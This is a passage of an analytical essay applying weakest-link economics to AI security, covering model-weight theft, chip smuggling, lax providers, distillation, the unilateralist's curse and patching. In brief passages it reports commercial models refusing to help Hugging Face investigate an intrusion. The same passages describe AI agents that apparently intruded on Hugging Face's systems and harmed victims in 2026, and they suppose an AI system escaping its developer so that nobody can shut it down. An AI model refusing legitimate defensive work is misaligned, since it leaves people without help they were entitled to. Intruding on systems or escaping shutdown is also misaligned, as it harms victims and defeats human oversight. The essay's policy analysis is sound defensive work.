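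A strong member can therefore achieve something on its own, but this also lets the others free ride again. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two members can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each nets 4. But a member who drops to 1 while the other stays at 2 nets 4.5, so they won't both keep contributing 2. In equilibrium, one member contributes 1 unit and nets 1, while the other contributes nothing and nets 3, so both are worse off than if each had contributed 2.

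This depends on how quickly the benefits tail off. Arce and Sandler give another example in which the benefits tail off more slowly. Matching at 2 is then an equilibrium, but so are several worse outcomes.

Weaker-link goods also give a theoretical reason to doubt Hirshleifer's optimism about trust. With reasonable assumptions about what members want, Cornes and Hartley's weaker-link game has only one equilibrium. As the rule gets closer to a strict minimum, this equilibrium generally ends up lower than the best weakest-link equilibrium if members are identical.

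For example, suppose each member divides 12 units between protection and private spending, and its satisfaction is its private spending multiplied by the shared level of protection. All members would prefer a common level of 6. As the rule for combining their protection approaches the strict minimum, the equilibrium approaches 4 with two members and 2 with five. If all n members start at the same level and one adds a unit, the shared level rises by only about 1/n of a unit, so members of larger groups have less reason to contribute.

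### One breach anywhere

So far X has been a level of protection, like the height of a dike. For many security problems it is more natural to ask how likely a breach is. Suppose a breach at any one member harms all of them, member i has a chance pᵢ of suffering one in a given year, and breaches are independent. The chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the members together. Each term is the chance that one member gets through the year safely, so the product is the chance that they all do.

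Take a group with four strong members at 2% a year and one weak member at 20%.

| Change | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|
| No change | 26.2% |
| One strong member halves its risk | 25.5% |
| All four strong members halve their risk | 23.2% |
| All four strong members eliminate their risk | 20.0% |
| The weak member halves its risk | 17.0% |
| The weak member gets down to 2% | 9.6% |

Halving the weak member's risk does more good than eliminating every other member's risk. A strong member that wants to be safer should probably spend its next dollar on the weak member's security. Strong members' precautions also protect them less when the weak member takes none. Economists call this interdependent security.

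Halving the weak member's risk from 20% removes ten percentage points, while halving a strong member's from 2% removes only one. The difference is much smaller when each risk is cut by one percentage point. Cutting the weak member's risk to 19% lowers P by about 0.9 percentage points, and cutting a strong member's to 1% lowers it by about 0.75. The case for concentrating on the weak member therefore rests mainly on its risk being easier to reduce. This is often plausible, because a member at 20% may have skipped basic precautions that a member at 2% took long ago, but it is not guaranteed.

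The number of members also matters more in the breach formula than in Varian's model. With a strict minimum, ten identical members are as safe as five. In the breach formula, every member adds some risk, however careful it is. If each member's risk is 2%, the group's risk is 9.6% with five members and 18.3% with ten, as in the earlier example of ten partners sharing a secret. A large enough group can therefore face an uncomfortable level of risk even if all its members meet the same high standard.

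### An attacker who can choose

The breach formula treats breaches like accidents that strike each member independently. A thief who wants something all five members hold might instead look for the easiest place to steal it.

Suppose the thief has time for one attempt, and each percentage is now the chance that an attempt on that member succeeds. The thief's chance of success is 5.6%, the average, if he picks a member at random, and 20% if he can tell which member is weakest.

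The strict weakest-link rule applies again here. The thief's chance of success stays at 20% even if the strong members eliminate their own risk, but it falls to 10% if the weak member reduces its risk to 10%. Once all five are at 2%, the group becomes safer only if all of them improve, because the thief will otherwise target a member that hasn't.

If failed attempts have no downside and don't alert anyone, a thief can instead try all five members in turn and has a 26.2% chance of succeeding at least once. So the strong members' precautions help against a persistent attacker, but not against one who gets a single well-informed attempt. Most real attackers are probably somewhere in between.

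Attackers also respond to how hard the target is. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost-benefit ratio is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender must make an all-out effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep that necessary. In a weakest-link group, the attacker would want to target the member with the highest ratio, even if it could never win against the others.

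The weakest-link model assumes that a breach harms every member. If it harmed only the member who was breached, each member would want to be slightly better protected than its neighbour, so that thieves would target the neighbour instead. Members might then spend more on protection than is good for the group, because much of that spending would only divert thieves from one member to another.

### What the model assumes

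The three-state example assumes that every state knows what the others want and what their efforts cost. Governments seldom know this about each other. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which members know only their own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. Payments make the problem worse, because a state that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance. The keen state in the example can afford to pay at most 5.625, so even a small exaggeration could prevent a deal.

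The members must also be able to measure their contributions on a common scale, which is easy with dikes. With computer security, one state may have better guards and another better software, and it may not be obvious which is the weakest link until somebody breaks in.

The model also assumes that every state wants some protection. Even the reluctant state wants a level of 3. A state that hoped to profit from breaches elsewhere might want a level of 0, and under a strict minimum everyone's protection would then be 0. The others could still offer to pay that state to raise its level, but the payment would closely resemble a ransom and might encourage other states to become reluctant.

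The most serious criticism is that members may be able to protect themselves separately. Brooks points out that an islander in Hirshleifer's story could build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour, so that the neighbour's half could flood without affecting theirs. He thinks most standard examples of weakest links fail in a similar way. People often say that a wartime convoy travels at the speed of its slowest ship, but Atlantic convoys left ships with engine trouble behind, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the way alone because she was fast enough to avoid submarines. In the First World War, the enemy could overrun part of a front without the whole front collapsing.

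This matters for AI because some victims can build their own defenses behind the shared ones, as Hugging Face did when it caught OpenAI's agents by itself. If a member can do this at a reasonable cost, the weakest member no longer determines how secure everyone is.

Inner walls cost extra, though. Brooks imagines a square island split evenly between two owners. An owner who relies on the neighbour builds only along their own coast, which takes two side-lengths of dike. An owner who doesn't also builds a wall down the middle, for a total of three. The other owner can then use the middle wall and needs only two more lengths, so together they build five. If they cooperate, they need only the four sides of the island. Neither owner needs an agreement to stay dry, but they may still want one to save the cost of the extra wall.

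## Which AI risks follow the least protected member

A risk follows the weakest-link rule if a failure at one member harms all the others and the others can't protect themselves separately at a reasonable cost. Several AI risks meet both conditions, usually with qualifications. Others depend on the members' combined efforts or on the efforts of the most effective member.

### Stolen weights

Theft of model weights most closely resembles Hirshleifer's island. If a company keeps copies of its model in four data centres, a thief needs to steal only one, and the stolen copy works as well as the rest.

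The standard reference on guarding weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. They estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the matching class.

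| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't targeting this developer in particular |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3 at the time. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers' levels are not public, so it is hard to tell how much they have improved since then. There is also no settled test for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn SL5 into specific requirements for data centres, came out only in 2026.

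A US rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of model weights, but the government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government could have used export licences to set security conditions for copies held abroad, though licences wouldn't have stopped a thief.

RAND's security levels help show when the least protected copy matters. Suppose an alliance keeps three copies of a model at SL4 and a fourth at SL2. A crime syndicate would probably fail against the first three, so its chances depend almost entirely on the fourth. Raising that copy to SL4 would shut out the syndicate and most ordinary state operations. It would help much less against a state that made the theft a top priority, because that state might get into any of the four.

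A member of the alliance could also steal the weights itself. RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would steal weights in secret, but warned that they are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil. A company that places a copy in a partner country must therefore trust that country's government as well as the people guarding the copy.

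The weakest-link rule applies less strictly when several developers hold different models. A thief who would accept any frontier model can target the worst-guarded developer, but one who wants the best model has to steal it from whoever has it. If the worst-guarded developer is ten months behind the leader, its carelessness exposes everyone to a model that may still be dangerous but is less advanced than the leader's.

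Weights are also easier to guard than the knowledge of how to make them, because they are huge files that most staff never need to copy. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give away some of the techniques that improve AI systems. The weakest link for these techniques may therefore be one engineer who says too much at an otherwise well-guarded company.

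### Chips and rented computing

A thief doesn't need many chips to use a stolen model. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. Access to chips matters more to someone who wants to train a frontier model or serve millions of users.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The two main ways round the restrictions have been smuggling chips through third countries and renting computing power from data centres abroad.

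The largest documented smuggling case is in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of a US server manufacturer and two other men used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025. The men allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, then reused some for a US government inspection after moving serial-number stickers with a hair dryer.

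Other cases involve similar routes. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged route through Thailand. Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026) reports that the first order, for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, fell through after the chip manufacturer couldn't verify a legitimate user in Thailand. A second order through another Thai company also fell through. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes another alleged scheme, which used false paperwork and shipments through several countries. All of these are accusations, not court findings.

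The risk from chip smuggling depends on how many chips get through in total, which depends on how much each route can carry. Smugglers look for the country with the poorest checks, but that country may not be able to pass on all the chips they want. Suppose buyers in a barred country want 100,000 chips, and three transit countries could each pass on 40,000. Closing one route cuts the flow to 80,000 and closing two cuts it to 40,000, so each country's effort counts. If one country could pass on all 100,000 alone, closing the other two would achieve nothing, and the weakest-link rule would apply. The $510 million that allegedly went through a single company in a few weeks suggests that one route can carry a lot.

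China probably gets more computing power by renting chips remotely than by smuggling them. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, most of China's computing power comes from domestic companies and remote access, and smuggled chips make up a smaller but real part. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, so data centres there would supply roughly 18% of China's total for 2026.

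The US government left this route open for years, perhaps deliberately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested several possible reasons: rentals let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept business with American cloud providers, and gave the government access it could threaten to cut off. If so, the United States tolerated a weak link because it benefited from it.

The US changed course on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of controlled chips now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or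 another country under US arms restrictions. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, so a Chinese customer can't escape it by moving from Malaysia to another country. It also covers chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence, and suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers.

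The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees an elevated risk of diversion. When reviewing an application, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. A country that tightens its checks may therefore get chips more easily. The Vanguard USA adds that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. In terms of the three-state example, the United States is trying to raise the reluctant state's effort with both a reward and a penalty.

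One powerful member can do this because the chips depend on its technology. It still has to find out where they are and who is using them, and the replica servers show how hard that can be. The new rule also probably doesn't reach Chinese customers who rent from a data centre in Virginia, because it works through exports and transfers abroad. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that a sale to a US company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

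### Misuse through the laxest provider

Developers that sell access to a model can check their customers, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. A criminal who fails one developer's checks can try another, but this helps only if the other developer's model is good enough for the job.

Suppose three providers sell models that score 10, 8 and 5 for hacking ability. The first checks every customer carefully, the second checks some of them, and the third checks nobody. A criminal whose plan needs a score of 4 will use the third provider, and one who needs 7 will use the second. Only a criminal who needs 9 or 10 has to get past the first. The laxest provider therefore sets the level of protection for everything its model can do. Once the third provider's model reaches 8, the second provider's checks no longer protect anyone.

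An open-weight model is the extreme case, because anyone who downloads it can run it without any checks. Hugging Face turned to one when commercial models refused to help it investigate OpenAI's intrusion, and an attacker could do the same.

Stricter laws in one country help only if the capable models are there. Britain could require careful checks from every provider in London, but its hospitals would still be exposed to somebody using a lax provider elsewhere. The hospitals can protect themselves to some extent, so this risk depends less on the least protected country than the risk of theft does, where the harm can come from anyone who gets hold of a stolen copy of a model.

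A rival can also copy a model through its interface by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, which doesn't require stealing the weights. This is called distillation. The new model gains some of the original's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards. RAND included distillation among its 38 attacks, although the experts it consulted agreed that they were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

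Distillation follows a different rule from ordinary misuse because a criminal may need only one helpful answer, while a copier needs a great many and can collect them from several places. Suppose a copier wants ten million answers and five companies resell access to the same model. If each reseller cuts off suspicious customers after one million answers, the copier can get five million. If one reseller has no limit, the copier can get all ten million there. The weakest link therefore determines the outcome only when a reseller has no limit; otherwise, the copier can get at most the sum of the limits. The limits would also work better if the resellers shared the names of suspicious customers, because a copier using all five may look ordinary to each of them.

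### Release by the most optimistic developer

Harm can also come from a well-meaning developer that has passed every security check. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea. The most optimistic person effectively makes the decision, and is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

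Suppose five developers have each built a similar model and are deciding whether to publish its weights. Publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, but none of them knows this. Each makes an independent estimate that is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero.

A single developer would wrongly publish 16% of the time. By the formula for a breach anywhere, the chance that at least one developer does so is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten, even though none of them is careless or selfish. The risk in this example comes mostly from the number of developers. Replacing one of the five with a sloppier developer, whose error is twice as large, raises the chance only from 58% to 65%.

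The developers could correct for the curse by agreeing on a higher bar. If each of the five published only when its estimate was above 0.83, the chance of a harmful release would fall back to 16%. They would lose very little, because if the model were beneficial, with a value of +1, there would still be a 98.5% chance that at least one of them published it. But if one developer ignored the agreement and kept its bar at zero, the chance of a harmful release would be 27%. The other four developers' restraint still reduces the risk, so preventing a harmful release is a weaker-link good rather than a strict minimum.

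Real developers' mistakes are not independent. Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same research and use similar tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If they all made exactly the same ones, the chance of a harmful release would be 16% again, however many developers there were. For five developers, the true figure is unknown but presumably between 16% and 58%.

A veto has the opposite problem. If five governments each had to approve a release that would do good, and made errors of the same size, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocked it. This is a reason against giving every member the power to stop a model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by talking first, taking a vote or following whoever has the best information.

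The unilateralist's curse matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that only sells access can withdraw a model if it was too optimistic about the risks. Withdrawing it doesn't help those already harmed, however.

Loss of control needs separate treatment because nobody chooses it. In the incidents of 2026, each agent harmed particular victims, and better protection of those victims' own systems could have prevented some of the harm. The harm from accidents like these depends on developers' combined precautions, since every developer that isolates its tests properly removes some of it, whatever the others do. The weakest-link rule would apply to a much worse accident, in which an AI system spread beyond its developer's reach and nobody could shut it down. One developer could then cause harm that the others could not prevent, however careful they were.

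### Software flaws and slow patching

In June 2026 the Five Eyes governments warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were months away from being widely available. In an opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a former intelligence official argues that attackers will reach old systems and slow patchers first, and calls them the "slowest links". He concedes that outside experts did not consider the threat wholly new, and that the agencies mostly recommended familiar precautions.

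Finding a software flaw and writing a patch is a best-shot good, because one capable team can do it for everyone who uses the software, but only if it shares what it finds. An intelligence agency that keeps a flaw secret to use against foreign targets also leaves its allies exposed.

Each organisation then has to install the fix on its own computers. A hospital that does so promptly is protected against that flaw even if other hospitals are slow, so installing the fix is mostly a private good. It becomes a weaker-link good when organisations share a network or a supplier, as the victims of the Salesloft–Drift breach did.

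Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published fix. Suppose an organisation takes 14 days to install fixes, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. The organisation installs the fix in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the organisation is exposed for 12 days. A strong member that finds and publishes more flaws could therefore make slow members less safe, at least for a while.

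### Tests and defensive tools

A good test for dangerous abilities is another best-shot good. If one institute works out how to measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack, others can use the method, so the weakest institute doesn't hold the rest back. The main worry is free riding, since every government has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

The best tests may also stay secret. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. According to The Cipher Brief, the order also asks developers to give the government voluntary access to such models for up to 30 days before release. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but it also means other countries benefit only if Washington shares the results.

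Defensive tools are easier to share, because one strong member can supply them to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that give operators of critical infrastructure access to AI models to find flaws in their own systems. But each of the other members needs its own staff to use the tools and act on what they find. A rural hospital may have no one who can do this, and the essay identifies the shortage of skilled people as the harder problem.

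### If open-weight models catch up within months

The most serious objection to guarding model weights is that equally capable models may soon be public anyway. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by months, and the UK AI Security Institute found a lag of months for hacking tasks in July 2026. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in July 2026, as a major step towards closing the gap. RAND itself accepts that guarding copies of a model is pointless once its weights are public. If an equally capable open-weight model will be available in six months, even the best security keeps the capability from thieves for only six months.

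This is largely right, and it means that guarding weights delays the danger without removing it. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Its developer gives defenders early access, and they fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If the weights stay safe until an equivalent open-weight model appears after six months, 125 flaws will remain for attackers to find. If a thief gets the weights after one month, about 700 will remain. If defenders fix nothing, attackers will find all 1,000 in either case, and protecting the weights will only have delayed the harm.

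The objection is strongest for biological misuse, one of the risks that many people fear most, because a six-month lag would help less against it. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it is likely to take longer than six months.

But the objection underestimates the value of security. A thief may take a model that its developer hasn't released. If the developer keeps a model in-house for three months, and open-weight models catch up six months after its release, the thief gains nine months. A state that steals every new model also avoids always being behind, even if only by a few months, as it would be if it had to wait for open-weight models. And a data centre built to withstand state attacks protects the next model as well as the current one.

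The lag also probably depends partly on the other risks in this section, because a developer that can rent restricted chips, distil a rival's model or learn its techniques from a former employee should catch up sooner. Guarding weights would do less than it seems to if those routes stayed open. Closing them would lengthen the lag and make it more worthwhile to guard weights.

No government can lengthen the lag by much on its own if capable developers elsewhere keep publishing their models. Business Standard reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban might keep American companies from using them, but it would not remove copies already downloaded in other countries. Restrictions cannot take back abilities that an open-weight model already has, so the remaining protection has to come from defenders.

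The table shows which rule fits each risk best.

| Risk or task | Rule | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of one model held in several places | Weakest link | Whoever holds the worst-guarded copy |
| Theft of any frontier model | Weakest link among developers with such models | The worst-guarded of those developers |
| Diversion of chips and computing | Total effort, or weakest link if one route can carry everything | Transit countries and data centres, and the United States through its licences |
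| Misuse of a model | Weakest link among providers whose models can do the job | The laxest of those providers, including any open-weight developer |
| Copying through an interface | Total effort, or weakest link if one seller has no limit | Everyone who sells access to the model |
| Harmful release of weights | Weaker link | The most optimistic developer, though the others' restraint helps |
| Accidents that harm particular victims | Total effort | All developers, and the victims through their own defences |
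| An accident that nobody can contain | Weakest link | Any developer able to cause one |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Best shot, if shared | The most capable team |
| Installing fixes | Mostly private, weaker link where systems connect | Each organisation, and the slowest one on a shared network |
| Test methods and defensive tools | Best shot, if shared | The strongest member willing to share |

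## Why members underprotect and what raises the minimum

A member that underprotects may be free riding, may fear that the others won't do their share, or may be unable to pay. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask what the member would do if the others protected themselves better. A free rider would do less, a fearful member would do more, and a member without the money would change nothing.

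### Free riding

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why NATO's larger members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones, although the Europeans were much closer to the Soviet army. They argued that deterrence is a public good. If an enemy dares not attack the alliance, every member is safe, whatever it spent. Each government therefore buys defence only until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that government, ignoring its value to allies.

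They illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that pay the same price for defence. Big Atlantis values defence more and would buy more of it on its own. Once the two are allies, Big Atlantis already supplies more than Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing and Big Atlantis pays for everything. The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis puts some of what it saves back into defence. The alliance still has too little defence, because Big Atlantis doesn't count the benefit to Little Atlantis when deciding how much to buy.

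NATO's spending in 1964 fitted this fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across 14 members, larger economies tended to spend a larger share on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match). Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy and the second-highest share, but its forces were also fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Members free ride less when their spending also brings them private benefits, and *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys later work that built such benefits into the theory. An odd implication is that allies who distrust each other may keep larger forces.

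In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, free riding stops if members split the cost of each extra unit of the shared good in proportion to what it is worth to each. Suppose a new method for testing AI models costs 10 and is worth 6 to one government and 5 to another. Neither would pay for it alone. If they split the cost 6 to 5, the first pays about 5.5, the second pays about 4.5, and both gain.

Free riding explains underfunded tests and defensive tools much better than it explains badly guarded model weights, because a poorly guarded copy gets no protection from better-guarded copies elsewhere.

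### Fear that others will not act

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, describe a group whose members would protect themselves if they were sure the others would too. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt to the plane in London. Nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London.

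Suppose there are two members. An unprotected member has a probability p = 0.2 of a breach of its own and a probability q = 0.1 of causing a loss to its partner. A loss L costs 1,000, and a member can suffer it only once. Protection costs 190 (Kunreuther and Heal use 185) and removes a member's own risk but not the risk from its partner. The table shows a member's expected cost.

| | Partner protects | Partner does not |
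|---|---|---|
| Member protects | 190 | 190 + 100 = 290 |
| Member does not | 200 | 200 + 80 = 280 |

The spill-over adds only 80 in the bottom row because there is a 20% chance that the member has already suffered the loss through its own breach.

Protecting reduces a member's loss by 10 if its partner also protects, but increases it by 10 if its partner doesn't. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both members protect and lose 190 each, or neither protects and they lose 280 each.

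Protecting is worthwhile if it costs less than pL = 200 when the partner protects, and less than p(1 − q)L = 180 when the partner doesn't. The second limit is lower because one time in ten the partner's failure would cause the loss anyway, wasting the money spent on protection.

When protection costs more than 200, a credible promise from the partner is no longer enough, as it was at 190. At a cost of 250, both members would still be better off if both protected, since each would lose 250 instead of 280. But each could then cut its own loss to 200 by stopping while the other continued, so somebody has to enforce the promise.

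The number of members matters a lot if one failure can harm all of them. A suitcase bomb destroys only one plane, so Kunreuther and Heal's lower limit is still about 181 with ten airlines. On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others, so when k other members are unprotected, protection is worthwhile only if it costs less than 200 × 0.9ᵏ. Theft of model weights is more like the network case, because a thief can use one stolen copy against every member.

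| Other members unprotected | Highest cost at which protecting pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 2 | 162 |
| 3 | 146 |
| 4 | 131 |
| 9 | 77 |

When members' costs differ, one member's decision to protect can lead all the others to protect, which economists call tipping. Suppose protection costs the five members of a network 140, 155, 170, 190 and 195. At first nobody protects, because each member faces four unprotected others and would pay at most 131. If the others persuade the member with a cost of 195 to protect anyway, the member with a cost of 140 faces only three unprotected others. Its limit rises to 146, so it protects too. That leads the members with costs of 155, 170 and 190 to protect, in that order. The limit for the member with a cost of 195 is then 200, so it continues to protect without any persuasion.

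Persuading the 140 member first would achieve nothing further, because everyone else's limit would rise only to 146. The effort has to go to one of the two members for whom protection is most expensive. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping when members differ, and their *Interdependent Security: A General Model* adds that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to use.

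Tipping can also lead members to stop protecting. If all five are protecting and a budget crisis forces the 140 member to stop, everyone else's limit falls to 180. The 190 and 195 members then stop, followed by the other two.

### Students in a laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to each other. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1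 earned 10 cents.

Nobody could gain by undercutting a group that was at 7. Even so, 72% of the students had dropped to 1 within ten rounds.

This was reasonable, because choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else does so is better than even. Suppose a student is 95% sure of each of 15 others, and they choose independently. The chance that all 15 choose 7 is 46%. With only one partner it would be 95%, and pairs did do much better. In *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that pairs who stayed together could settle on the best outcome, but students who got a new partner each round could not.

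The experimenters also made effort free for a few rounds, and almost everyone chose 7. When the cost returned, 84% of the students fell to 1 within five rounds, so the group's good record did not keep effort high for long.

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, ran a similar game for 30 rounds with groups of 8 and 24, mostly business and economics students in Maastricht. In half the set-ups, students could choose their partners. Two students dealt with each other only if both agreed, and each student's payment depended on the lowest effort among their partners. Excluding people was expensive, because a student who dealt with only half the group earned only half as much.

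| Group size | Could they choose partners? | Average effort | Average lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 4.00 | 2.93 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.85 | 6.27 |
| 24 | No | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| 24 | Yes | 6.83 | 5.41 |

Students who made a high effort often refused to deal with those who made a low one, and slightly more than half of these refusals lowered the refusing student's own earnings in the short run. Most of the excluded students then raised their effort, and the others let them back in. In the groups of 24, the share of possible pairs who dealt with each other fell to 59% in the third round but was at least 97% from the eleventh round on. By the end, the threat of exclusion was enough to keep effort high, and hardly anyone was still excluded.

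These experiments are good evidence that a group can get stuck at a low level that none of its members wants, even when their interests don't conflict, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens to governments. Governments can talk, sign agreements and deal with the same partners for decades, and Devetag and Ortmann found that communication and repeated dealings both help. They expect failures to be the exception outside the laboratory, though they complain that researchers have paid little attention to whether laboratory results apply there.

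The result on choosing partners is harder to apply to AI. The students could see everyone's past choices, while governments often can't see how well a partner guards its data centres. More importantly, an excluded student could no longer harm the others, but a state outside an alliance can still lose a model that endangers everyone inside it. The comparison for groups of 24 also depends on only three groups of each kind.

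### Members that cannot pay

Some members trust their partners and want better protection, but lack the money or staff for it. Kunreuther and Heal mention in a footnote that if airlines felt they couldn't afford screening even when every other airline had it, they would resist an industry rule requiring it and ask the government to pay.

Poor states can make a large effort and still fall short. Turkey spent 5.8% of its national product on defence in 1964, a bigger share than Germany's 5.5%, but this came to about $390 million against Germany's $4.9 billion. This matters for AI because a data centre that can keep out state hackers probably costs a poor country about as much as a rich one. Dividing the effort more fairly, as a share of income, would not bring the poor country's data centre up to that level of security.

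Outsiders may find it hard to distinguish a government that can't pay from one that would rather not, particularly if aid is on offer.

### A checked minimum standard

If fear is holding members back, a common rule may be all they need. In the two-member game, each would willingly pay 190 for protection if it knew the other had to as well. Kunreuther and Heal recommend considering well-enforced regulation in this situation, possibly with inspections by outside firms. They calculate that a fine has to make up the difference between the cost of protection and the most a member would willingly pay for it when nobody else protects. With two members, a fine of just over 10 is enough. With ten members on a network, it has to be about 113, but a fine that works is cheap because nobody ends up paying it.

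A standard without checks is unlikely to raise protection much. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that NATO's members had repeatedly failed to supply the number of divisions they themselves had called necessary.

Another weakness appears when each government checks only its own companies. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each member licensed its own exporters.

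In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the controls. The export papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom about the sale in late 1985. Japanese officials at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the affair became public only in 1987.

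The Soviet Union needed only a few machines, so it didn't matter how carefully the other members checked their exporters. Analysts disagree about how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

CoCom itself had no power to punish anyone. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year and lengthened the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, along with most federal purchases from its parent company, and imposed similar penalties on Kongsberg. Japan and Norway both tightened their controls, so American pressure seems to have worked, but only because these companies wanted to sell to Americans. No other member could have put the same pressure on the United States. That is a problem for any AI standard enforced this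 way, because so many leading developers are American.

### Payment and aid in kind

A standard does little for a member that can't afford to meet it. The others can give it money or provide the protection themselves. Payment may also persuade a member that could afford protection but values it less, like the reluctant state in the earlier three-state example. In 2002 Sandler and another economist, Simon Vicary, analysed both giving money and providing protection directly for weakest-link goods.

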